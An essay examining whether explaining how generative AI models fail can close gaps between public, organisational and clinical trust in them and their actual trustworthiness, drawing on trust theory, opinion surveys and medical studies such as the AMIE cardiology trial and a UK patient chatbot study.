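# Trust gaps in deploying generative AI in health, finance and defence, and whether explanations of model failure can close them

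## Trust, trustworthiness and failure modes

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content on request. Those at issue in hospitals, banks and armed forces are mostly large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Surveys find that these systems are both widely used and widely distrusted, and some people trust them more than they should. One popular remedy is to explain how the models fail. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how trust and failure are defined.

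Some of the difficulty comes from how a language model writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Suppose a model summarising a patient's chart has reached the words "the daily dose is", and gives "five" a probability of 90% and "fifty" 10%. On the same chart, about one run in ten will print "fifty", in prose as fluent as the rest. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements that gives its authors' own views, attributes the variation in output to this random draw. It describes hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, as the result of an unlikely draw. This can't explain every hallucination, because the probabilities reflect how well a token continues the text, not whether it is true.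 Sometimes the false token is the likeliest, and the model will then make the same mistake on most runs.

### Trust and reliance

In organisational research, an influential definition of trust is "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust therefore arises only when the person has something to lose. It also depends on the task. Mayer and colleagues consider "Do you trust them?" an incomplete question until one adds "to do what?", because ability at one task may not carry over to another. A hospital might sensibly trust a model to shorten a discharge letter but not to choose a drug.

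The definition was written for people, and it excludes things without a will. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. A language model is hard to classify because it falls somewhere between a colleague and the weather. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea only to automation to which the user attributes intent, which a chatbot that writes in the first person tends to encourage. On this account, a user trusts a model if the user believes it can keep to a "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. The contract is the standard of behaviour at stake, such as correct answers or equal treatment of different groups of patients.

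Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. Mayer and colleagues connected the two by proposing that a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. Two nurses who trust a tool equally may therefore treat it differently if one works in intensive care and perceives more risk there. On this view, monitoring is a sign that someone is not taking the risk. A doctor who checks every line of a machine-written note against the recording of the consultation is using the system but hardly relying on it.

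People can even rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) drew on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, who had low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, and had high trust in human experts but relied on them little. Social barriers to approaching an expert were part of the reason. Interviews can't establish how common this pattern is, but they do show that survey answers about trust are a poor guide to what people do.

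How much people rely on AI advice does not show whether they rely on it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and separates overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A person who accepts everything from a fairly accurate system will score well on most tasks, but the paper classes this as compliance rather than appropriate reliance, because the person has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad.

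### Warranted trust and the two directions of a trust gap

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. People can trust a bad model, distrust a good one, or trust a good one for a bad reason. In their example of the last case, a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. This trust will often turn out well, because projects with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But it is unwarranted, because the user would go on trusting the model if someone made it worse and left the interface alone. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the user's trust.

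Jacovi and colleagues set out an experiment based on this definition, in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically manipulate the system's trustworthiness and then measure how much users rely on the system. Reliance is easier to observe than trust, but judging by the students discussed above, it is uncertain evidence of trust.

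A trust gap is a mismatch between trust and trustworthiness, in either direction, although surveys may use the phrase for low trust alone. For an excess of trust, Jacovi and colleagues point to a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. For a shortfall, bank capital rules provide an example. They require the projections of certain credit-risk models to be "plausible and intuitive", and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing Dutch supervisors, note that AI sometimes gives unintuitive results that turn out to estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do. A bank that threw such results away because they looked odd would be distrusting the better estimate. (The credit models in question need not be generative, but the same thing could happen with a language model.)

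These two gaps need opposite corrections. If the doctors learned where their tool goes wrong, their trust in it should fall, which would be a success. Jacovi and colleagues count warranted distrust of an untrustworthy system among the proper aims of explanation.

Users can also misplace their trust even when its overall level matches the model's overall accuracy. A user who correctly believes that a model is right nine times in ten may still accept the wrong answer and question one of the correct ones. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) emphasises whether users recognise the situations in which a system is more or less reliable and adapt to them, which average trust does not capture.

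### Errors and failure modes

Recognising such situations takes more than a list of past mistakes. In engineering, a failure mode is the "manner in which failure occurs" (Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary), such as a valve not opening or a software timeout running out too early. For language models, *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is a single wrong output, from a failure mode, which is a recurring, structured pattern of failure cases that share an error mechanism or an underlying cause. In a hypothetical example, one wrong dose in a letter is a failure case, while a tendency to misplace the decimal point whenever the model works out a child's dose from body weight is a failure mode.

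*ProbeLLM* describes software that generates new test questions with answers it can verify, some on fresh topics and some as small variations on questions the model has already got wrong. It groups the resulting failures by both the type of error and the subject of the question. Then it compares failures from the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. Users would care most about this last comparison, because it indicates where the failures stop. If a model made mistakes only when working out children's doses from body weight, a general warning that it is "bad at children's doses" would discourage people from using it for other dosing questions that it answers correctly.

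A failure mode in a language model is usually a higher error rate under certain conditions, since the same input may give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Some failure modes don't show up in any single output. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes, including faulty calls to outside tools, reasoning that drifts over many steps, and version drift.

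There is some evidence that the same kinds of error recur. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a count in which two error types account for 86.35% of failures across 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. One type, AssertionError, typically means that the program failed a test, and the other, NameError, that it used an undefined name. Both labels describe what went wrong after the code was run, so knowing them doesn't let a programmer predict which requests the model will get wrong.

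### What knowledge of a failure mode can be worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a human check catches every error. One user accepts all the outputs, including the 100 errors. Another checks them all, which avoids every error but saves no labour. A third user knows that 80 of the errors fall in 200 cases that the user can recognise beforehand, and checks only those 200. This leaves 20 errors among the 800 unchecked outputs, a rate of 2.5%. For comparison, the table adds a user who checks 200 outputs at random.

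| What the user does | Outputs to check | Errors left (on average) | Error rate among unchecked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 0 | none unchecked |
| Checks 200 at random | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| Checks the 200 risky cases | 200 | 20 | 2.5% |

For the same labour, then, the knowledge is worth 60 errors. The model itself is no better than before.

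The value of knowing a failure mode depends on the stakes. Suppose a check costs *c* and a missed error costs *L*. Checking an output is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by *L*, is greater than *c*. A user who knows only the overall error rate of 10% should check everything if *L* is above 10*c* and nothing if it is below. For a user who knows the failure mode, the chance of an error is 40% in the 200 risky cases and 2.5% in the rest, so the risky cases are worth checking when *L* is above 2.5*c* and the rest only when it is above 40*c*. If *L* is 20*c*, the less informed user checks all 1,000 cases, at a cost of 1,000*c*. The better informed user spends 200*c* on checks and loses 400*c* to errors, for a total of 600*c*. If *L* is above 40*c*, however, both users should check everything, and knowing the failure mode saves nothing. The loss from a wrong drug dose could easily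 be that large. Knowing a failure mode of this sort therefore seems to help most when errors are moderately serious. To help when errors are grave, the failure mode would have to leave far fewer than 20 errors outside the risky cases.

The example assumes that checking catches every error, which is optimistic. If people miss one error in ten, 8 of the 80 get through and the third user ends up with 28. The example also assumes that the errors stay in the same places, but a new version of the model could move them.

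Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point with a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does better on some kinds of case, a user can trust it more on those cases, even though its accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. The third user above knows where the errors fall but may not know why. The user could have learned where they fall from test results alone, and whether those results would count as an explanation depends on what one requires of an explanation.

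### The argument for explaining failure

The case for explanation as a remedy for distrust goes well beyond this example. It has four premises:

1. People distrust generative AI because they do not know how it fails.
2. Someone can find true explanations of those failures.
3. The people who decide whether to depend on a system can use the explanations.
4. Those who hold the information will disclose it.

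If all of them hold, explaining failures should bring trust closer to what the systems deserve.

People reason this way in financial supervision, for example. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call explainability "essential" for consumer trust, among other things, and think a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand. They report a similar view from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. They would still let banks use less explainable models that perform better, given adequate safeguards. The assumption is also common outside finance. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that guidelines and policy documents often call for explainable AI on the ground that it makes AI trustworthy. Most of this writing is about explaining a model's outputs in general. The proposal to explain failures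 is narrower but relies on the same reasoning.

Explaining how a model fails may not lead people to trust it. Their distrust may have another cause. Mayer and colleagues held that people judge others on ability, benevolence and integrity, and an account of a model's errors bears mainly on ability. Learning when a model gets doses wrong will not reassure a patient who suspects that the supplier is after her data. People can also predict someone's behaviour without trusting them. Employees who know that their manager always punishes the bearer of bad news keep bad news to themselves. An explanation of a model's failures may likewise give people a good reason not to use it. Mattioli and colleagues also point out that explainability does not imply trustworthiness and that some explanations mislead.

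A listener may fail to understand even a true explanation. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search in which the explainer goes through their own concepts one at a time until they find one the listener shares, and builds from there. If the explainer has *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the search takes *N*/(*K* + 1) steps on average. With 100 concepts, that is 20 steps if the listener shares four of them and 50 if the listener shares one. Each step takes time, so two honest and well-motivated people may reasonably give up before they succeed, and the listener must then decide whether to trust without an explanation. The paper therefore treats trust as a substitute for explanation rather than a result of it. The model's explainer searches blindly, whereas a good teacher would have some idea where to begin, so the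 result shows that explanation can fail under favourable conditions, not that it usually does.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that suppliers may be reluctant to explain how their models work or were trained, for proprietary reasons. Financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own language models, so a bank that wants an explanation has to ask a supplier with a commercial reason to withhold it.

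## What surveys show about distrust of AI and its causes

The first premise is that people distrust generative AI because they do not know how it fails. Surveys can test this only indirectly, because their questions are mostly about how well informed people feel about AI, not what they know about its errors. If the premise is right, distrust should centre on the quality of the output and ease as people learn about AI's weaknesses.

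### What the public trusts AI to do

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) wrote *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of the respondents, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. While 70% thought AI needs regulation, 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

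The figures for use and trust are less dramatic than they look. "Regularly" could mean once every few months, and 38% used AI weekly or daily. The 54% whom Gillespie and colleagues call wary consist of 35% who were unwilling to trust AI and 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. The 46% who were willing to trust AI is an average over four kinds of AI. The researchers asked each person about one kind, chosen at random. Willingness to trust was 42% for AI used in hiring and promotion, 44% for generative AI, 45% for AI in general and 52% for AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment.

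The researchers defined trust much as Mayer and colleagues did, and measured it by asking whether people would rely on a system's output and whether they would share information with it. Low trust in this survey need not come from doubts about accuracy, since a person could believe everything a chatbot writes and still refuse to show it a bank statement.

Other questions in the survey separate the two more clearly. On average, 65% of people had faith in AI's technical ability to give accurate and reliable output, while 52% thought it safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, where people rated AI least trustworthy, half thought it provides a helpful service but only a third thought it safe and secure to use. This counts against the first premise, because explanations of failure deal mostly with wrong output, and ability is the aspect of AI that people already trust most. The premise could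 still hold, since about a third of people lacked this faith and some dangers to users are also failure modes.

### Four objects of distrust

A person who says "I don't trust AI" may mean its output, the companies that make it, the government that should regulate it, or its effects on society. Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan US research organisation, asked 5,119 US adults about all four in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots.

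| Object of distrust | What Pew asked | Distrustful answers |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Is distrust of chatbots' accuracy a reason why you do not use them? (non-users only) | 45% a major reason, 30% a minor one |
| The company | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% not too much or none |
| The regulator | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 67% not too much or none |
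| The social effects | What will AI's impact on society be over the next 20 years? | 40% negative (16% positive) |

The percentages in the top row cannot be compared directly with the others, because only the 2,502 non-users answered that question.

An explanation of how a model fails is directly relevant to distrust of its output. Someone who avoids chatbots because she has heard that they make things up might start using one to reword letters if she learned that it often invents references but rarely changes a letter's meaning. The explanation might also confirm her distrust. But accuracy was not the reason that non-users gave most often. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, concern about the use of their personal information for 54%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%.

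The concern about personal information has more to do with the company than with the model's errors. Someone could explain how a model failed when it repeated private details from its training data, but a company that sells its customers' conversations has made a business decision. Among all adults, 71% expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which distrust extends to the technology executives who promote AI. A company might earn some trust by being frank about its model's failures, since people also judge others on their integrity. But the public would have to believe that the company had not left out the worst failures, and people who doubt the company have little reason to believe that.

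Confidence in the regulator seems to depend heavily on politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Pew answers down by party. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. The models also changed, but they changed for both parties, so knowledge of how they fail can hardly explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Explanations of failure could still raise confidence indirectly over time, if they help the regulator write better rules.

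Social effects are the hardest of the four to address by explaining failures, because AI that works would cause many of them. People in the Melbourne study worried about job losses, less human contact and declining skills, as well as inaccurate results. A customer service model that never made a mistake would probably replace more staff than one that often did. In the Pew survey, 63% thought that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, which suggests that many people are worried partly by the improvement itself.

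None of this shows how much each of the four objects contributes to a person's distrust. Pew did not ask people to rank them, and they probably affect one another. Someone who thinks a company is careless may well expect its chatbot to be inaccurate, and might revise both opinions on learning that the company tests its model thoroughly.

### Whether people who know more trust more

Some evidence links knowledge of AI to trust in it. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees' trust in AI at work correlated with their knowledge of AI, their training in it and their confidence in using it, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.45 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one). Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in trust that each factor could account for statistically, about 5% to 20%. Experience of AI's benefits at work had a somewhat stronger correlation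 with trust, at 0.53, or 28% of the variation. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added up.

Countries show a similar pattern. In emerging economies, 64% of people reported at least moderate knowledge of AI, compared with 46% in advanced economies, and 57% were willing to trust it, compared with 39%. These differences remain after controlling for age and education, according to the study's summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits, which might encourage both trust and training.

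The direction of cause is therefore unclear, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that neither their correlations nor their statistical models establish it. People who trust AI may use it more and learn about it as they go. The measure of knowledge also does not fit the first premise well, because it is based on how informed people feel about AI, whether they think they understand when it is being used, and whether they feel able to use it appropriately. A person could answer all of this confidently without knowing any of the conditions under which a language model tends to go wrong. Although 60% of people thought they could use AI effectively, only 39% had had any training.

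Edelman, a public relations firm, comes closer to the first premise. In its account of a 2025 poll, it attributes hesitation about AI more to unfamiliarity than to bad experiences, and reports that confidence rises sharply as people use AI and find that it helps them. But unfamiliarity with AI covers much more than ignorance of its failures, and confidence rises here because people see AI succeed.

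Familiarity with AI doesn't always bring approval, either. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of US adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of the older group. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to expect a negative effect (39%) as those who had heard a little (41%), but they were also more likely to expect a positive one. These expectations concern AI's effect on society rather than the quality of its output, so a young person may find a chatbot reliable and still worry about its effect on jobs.

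The change over time fits the premise less well. In 17 countries, Gillespie and colleagues compared their results with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By late 2024, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy had fallen from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on them from 52% to 43%. The share who felt worried had risen from 49% to 62%. Trust fell even though people's rating of their own knowledge was the same on average in both years.

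Gillespie and colleagues think the decline probably reflects experience, with employees encountering hallucinations and other errors at work and going through "a healthy recalibration" of their trust. If so, people trusted the models less after learning something about how they fail, contrary to what the first premise implies. This may still have been an improvement if they had trusted the models too much before. However, the researchers did not test this explanation. The two surveys had different respondents, and "AI" probably brought different things to mind before and after ChatGPT.

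### A poll in which trust rose

The Axios article *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports that trust in AI rose from 41% to 55% in a US poll after people read about its uses. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,522 adults on 15 and 16 September 2026 and showed them 65 real examples. The most persuasive examples included a tool that flagged more than 130,000 at-risk veterans so that they could get care, a system that stops fraudulent payments, and one that found pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis.

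All 65 examples described benefits of AI. None explained how AI works or fails, yet trust rose by 14 points, so not knowing how AI fails can't be the only thing that keeps stated trust low. Most of the leading examples involved systems that detect or predict something rather than write text, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot deserves more trust.

Sampling error cannot explain the rise in the poll, as the margin of error was only 3 points either way. But comparing answers before and after cannot by itself separate the effect of the examples' content from that of the rest of the survey. People who have just considered 65 pieces of good news can easily guess which answer the pollster hopes for. They may also interpret the question differently the second time, thinking of cancer scans instead of deepfakes. Scribner mentions no control group. Having another group read 65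 neutral passages about AI and answer the same questions would have given better evidence of what the examples did. A follow-up some weeks later could have shown whether the effect lasted.

Even if the effect had lasted, it would not have been a gain in warranted trust, because the poll gave people no way to tell a good system from a bad one. The examples could have raised their trust in both. To test explanation as a remedy, researchers would have to give some people an account of a system's failures and others a list of its benefits, and see which group's trust matched the system's accuracy. Experiments on reliance are closer to this test than polls are.

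### What organisations report

The best direct support for the first premise comes from surveys of organisations by SAS, a software company, and IDC, a market research firm. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms with trusted AI practices report stronger returns, study finds* (2026), the latest SAS and IDC report found that 97.2% of users override AI recommendations at least sometimes. The most common reason was that the system could not explain its reasoning, whether or not the user thought the recommendation was correct. The survey covered 2,699 managers and specialists in banking, insurance, life sciences and public administration across 28 countries, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart.

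The 97.2% figure is less striking than it sounds. Suppose a system is wrong one time in ten and an employee sees 50 of its recommendations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is about 0.5%, so almost every careful employee would have good reason to override at least one. SAS's chief technology officer said that advanced agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, can have error rates above 25% on complex tasks. With error rates like these, a user who never overrode a recommendation would be more worrying than one who did. A more useful measure would be the share of recommendations that people override, along with how many of those were correct.

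The reason employees gave is better evidence. If they reject correct recommendations because nobody can explain them, they are relying on the system too little, and an explanation might help. But they lack an explanation of a particular recommendation, not of the system's failure modes. The researchers also found that employees were reluctant to rely on a system when they could not check whether its output was correct. An insurance clerk who receives a recommendation with a link to the relevant clause can check it without knowing how the model reached it. Some of the demand for explanations may therefore be a demand for ways to check the output.

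SAS sells software for governing and explaining AI, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It commissioned the 2025 edition of the research, and both editions rely on what organisations say about themselves. The 2026 report's best-known finding is that organisations with strong "trustworthy AI" practices were 15 times as likely to report strong or high returns on their AI projects (62% against 4%). As Standart points out, this does not mean that their returns were 15 times as high. It also does not show that the practices caused the returns, because firms whose projects succeed may have more money to spend on governance, and managers who rate their governance highly may rate their profits highly too.

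The 2025 edition, SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report*, is more relevant to excessive trust. Of its 2,375 respondents from IT and business departments, 78% claimed complete trust in AI, but only 40% reported advanced practices to make it trustworthy. The report places 46% of organisations in a "trust dilemma", meaning that they either underuse reliable systems or rely too much on unproven ones. Among respondents with the weakest practices, trust in generative AI was three times as high as trust in traditional machine learning, which the report describes as easier to explain. The report suggests that people tend to trust technology that seems human. If so, a lack of explanations did not stop these respondents from trusting generative AI.

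The 46% does not directly measure the gap between trust and trustworthiness, because "trustworthiness" here is an index of governance, explainability and similar practices. A bank can have an ethics committee and still use an inaccurate model. The size of the gap also depends on the researchers' cut-offs. If 78% of organisations trust AI completely and 40% have advanced practices, at least 18% must have both. Yet in banking, the sector with the largest share of organisations combining high trust with strong practices, that share was only 11%. The report must therefore have used stricter cut-offs for the 11% than for the 78% and 40%.

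The Melbourne study provides a comparison from outside SAS, although KPMG, which helped fund it, also advises companies on AI. It surveyed 32,352 employees, while SAS and IDC surveyed managers and specialists. Only 53% of the employees were willing to trust AI at work, compared with the 76% trust in generative AI that Cyprus Mail reports from the 2026 SAS and IDC survey. The questions also differed, and managers who chose a system may be inclined to think well of it.

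The first premise leaves out overreliance on AI, which many employees reported in their own behaviour. Two in three (66%) had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 42% at least sometimes and 24% only rarely. More than half (56%) had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, since people tend to play down behaviour that reflects badly on them. These answers are compatible with the 97.2%, because someone who overrides one recommendation that seems odd may accept the next ten unread. A good explanation of failure would have to make such employees more suspicious of some outputs.

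Distrust seems to be a minor reason for never using AI at work. Among the 27% of employees who never did, 58% said the tools were not helpful or necessary for their job, and 12% said they did not trust them. The share who cited distrust was higher, at 15% to 20%, in several advanced economies, including the United States and Australia. Explaining how the models fail would give most of those who did not cite distrust little reason to start.

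## Why hospitals, clinicians and patients hold back

Health care has three main uses for language models, and the typical errors differ. Models that write notes and summaries for the medical record may invent a finding or leave one out. Models that support a clinician's decisions can make the same errors and also recommend the wrong test or treatment. Chatbots that advise patients may get the urgency wrong, or give different advice when the question is worded differently. A clinician can catch errors in the first two uses before they affect the patient, but patients using a chatbot usually have to catch them alone.

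### Notes and summaries

Many US health systems already use language models in their record software, partly to summarise charts and draft messages. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) point out that this happened without scientific evaluation on a similar scale, so the benefits and harms are only partly known. The system in their own trial, which advises cardiologists, worked from written test reports, so its mistakes show what can go wrong when a model condenses a record. It described a heart muscle abnormality that the imaging report did not mention, confused measurements of the aorta during exercise with measurements at rest, and overlooked earlier heart attacks recorded in stress test reports.

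When a model summarises a patient's record, its omissions are harder to catch than its inventions. A doctor who reads in the summary that the patient is allergic to penicillin can look up the allergy in the record. If the summary leaves the allergy out, nothing prompts the doctor to look, and the only sure check is to read the whole record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A general warning that the model sometimes omits things would not help much, but knowing that it tends to miss history that appears only in test reports would let the doctor go straight to those reports.

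### Decision support and the AMIE trial

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental medical system that runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford and Google tested it on the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient's records, one with AMIE's help and one without, assigned at random. Both could see the written reports and the raw results, such as scans and heart tracings, while AMIE had only the reports. The cardiologist with AMIE could read its assessment and ask it questions in a chat window. A specialist in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

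The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one made without it in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others. The improvement was mainly in plans for treatment and further tests. The specialists had no clear preference on the diagnosis or on whether to refer the patient.

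The cardiologists also reported that AMIE produced hallucinations that were probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases (7 of 107). O'Sullivan and colleagues find it reassuring that cardiologists identify most hallucinations and that doctor and model together produced fewer errors overall. The reduction in errors is well supported, because the specialists did not know which assessments had involved AMIE. It is harder to establish that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, because the 6.5% counts only those a cardiologist noticed. The significant errors that remained in 14 AMIE-assisted assessments may include some that began as hallucinations nobody caught. Experiments can measure how much doctors miss by deliberately giving them wrong advice, but this trial did not do that.

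When a cardiologist questioned the abnormality that AMIE had invented, AMIE withdrew it. This helps only if the doctor is already suspicious enough to ask. The withdrawal is also informative only if AMIE would have kept a true finding under the same questioning, and the cardiologists' comments do not show whether it would.

One of AMIE's errors shows what a good explanation of failure could do. AMIE had two conflicting measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping and treated one as wrong. Both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests. AMIE could not take this into account because it had no access to the dates of imaging tests. The cause of the error is known, and a doctor can recognise when it might occur. A cardiologist who knew about it could ignore AMIE's comparisons of scans and still use the rest of its advice. Supplying the dates might be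 better still, since nobody would then have to remember the warning.

AI assistance does not always help doctors. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the same six written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than either group. The doctors' small gain from access to GPT-4 looks like underreliance, though they may also have asked it the wrong questions.

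Hospitals still have good reasons to wait after the AMIE trial. AMIE worked from past records at a single centre and did not take histories or examine patients. The trial measured specialists' opinions rather than patient outcomes. Those specialists came from the institution where researchers had refined AMIE's instructions, although different specialists did that work. The cardiologists knew when they had AMIE's help, which may have influenced their reports that it saved time in about half of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues, who ran the trial, do not consider language models ready for safe deployment and did not use AMIE in live care.

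### What clinicians give as their reasons

Doctors who know that these models fail may use them anyway. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Most had come across hallucinations, including contradictions and made-up references. Yet eight used AI daily and seven several times a week, most often for ideas about what might be wrong with a patient. They mainly used free tools on their own devices, and seven of their practices had no AI built into their systems, so the practices were holding back more than the doctors. The group was probably keener on AI than most trainees, because the researchers approached 48 people and spoke to those who agreed.

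These trainees knew that models make mistakes, but they had difficulty recognising a particular mistake. One said that noticing an error takes "a certain amount of knowledge", and several others said that checking depended on what they already knew. This is a problem because doctors often consult a model when their own knowledge runs out. Some trainees thought it was more tempting to accept an answer in general practice, where there is often no colleague at hand to ask. Three admitted that they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by what a model wrote.

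The first premise of the argument for explanation, that people distrust AI because they do not know how it fails, is therefore too broad for these doctors. They would need to know where a model fails, in terms they could apply without already knowing the answer. A warning that the model invents references meets that standard because anyone can look up a reference, but a warning that it sometimes suggests the wrong diagnosis does not help a doctor who doesn't already know the right one.

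Responsibility is another reason for caution. Fourteen of the 17 trainees stressed that the decision remained with the doctor. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital doctors in 2024 for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*. Some argued that they should remain responsible for decisions because they were legally accountable, and a few also thought it important to understand how AI reaches its conclusions. The doctors had used a system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. The researchers do not describe it as a language model, but the point about accountability would apply to one too.

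If doctors are liable for a mistake whether they or the model made it, an explanation of the model's failures can help them only by showing what to check, which can make mistakes less likely. It does not shift any of the loss to the supplier. It might even make a doctor's position worse, because a doctor who ignored a documented weakness would have less of an excuse than one who had never heard of it. Clinicians could reasonably want a supplier to share the liability as well as explain the errors.

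One of the hospital doctors had a different worry, that health insurers would press doctors to follow the AI to save money. Explaining the system's errors would not address this concern.

### Chatbots for patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people without medical training. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to imagine facing each one at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

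The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as people without one. The models alone were right about this in only 56.3% of cases, so the poor results were not due only to how people used them.

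| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition named in conversation with a user | Right course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The table shows that much of the loss occurred during the conversation. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the model had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap. A hospital that chose a chatbot by testing models without patients might not pick the one that works best with them.

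An even larger loss came afterwards: 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users went on to list, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. A warning that chatbots miss things when people leave out symptoms might reduce the first loss, but it would do little for the second, because users had seen the right answer and could not tell it from the wrong ones.

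Doctors fill gaps in a patient's account by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. The chatbots in the Oxford study sometimes asked questions too, but users often had to know what to mention.

Advice could also change for no good reason. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. A chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference in wording or the random choice of tokens may have caused this. Either way, a patient who sees only one answer cannot know that another user received the opposite advice.

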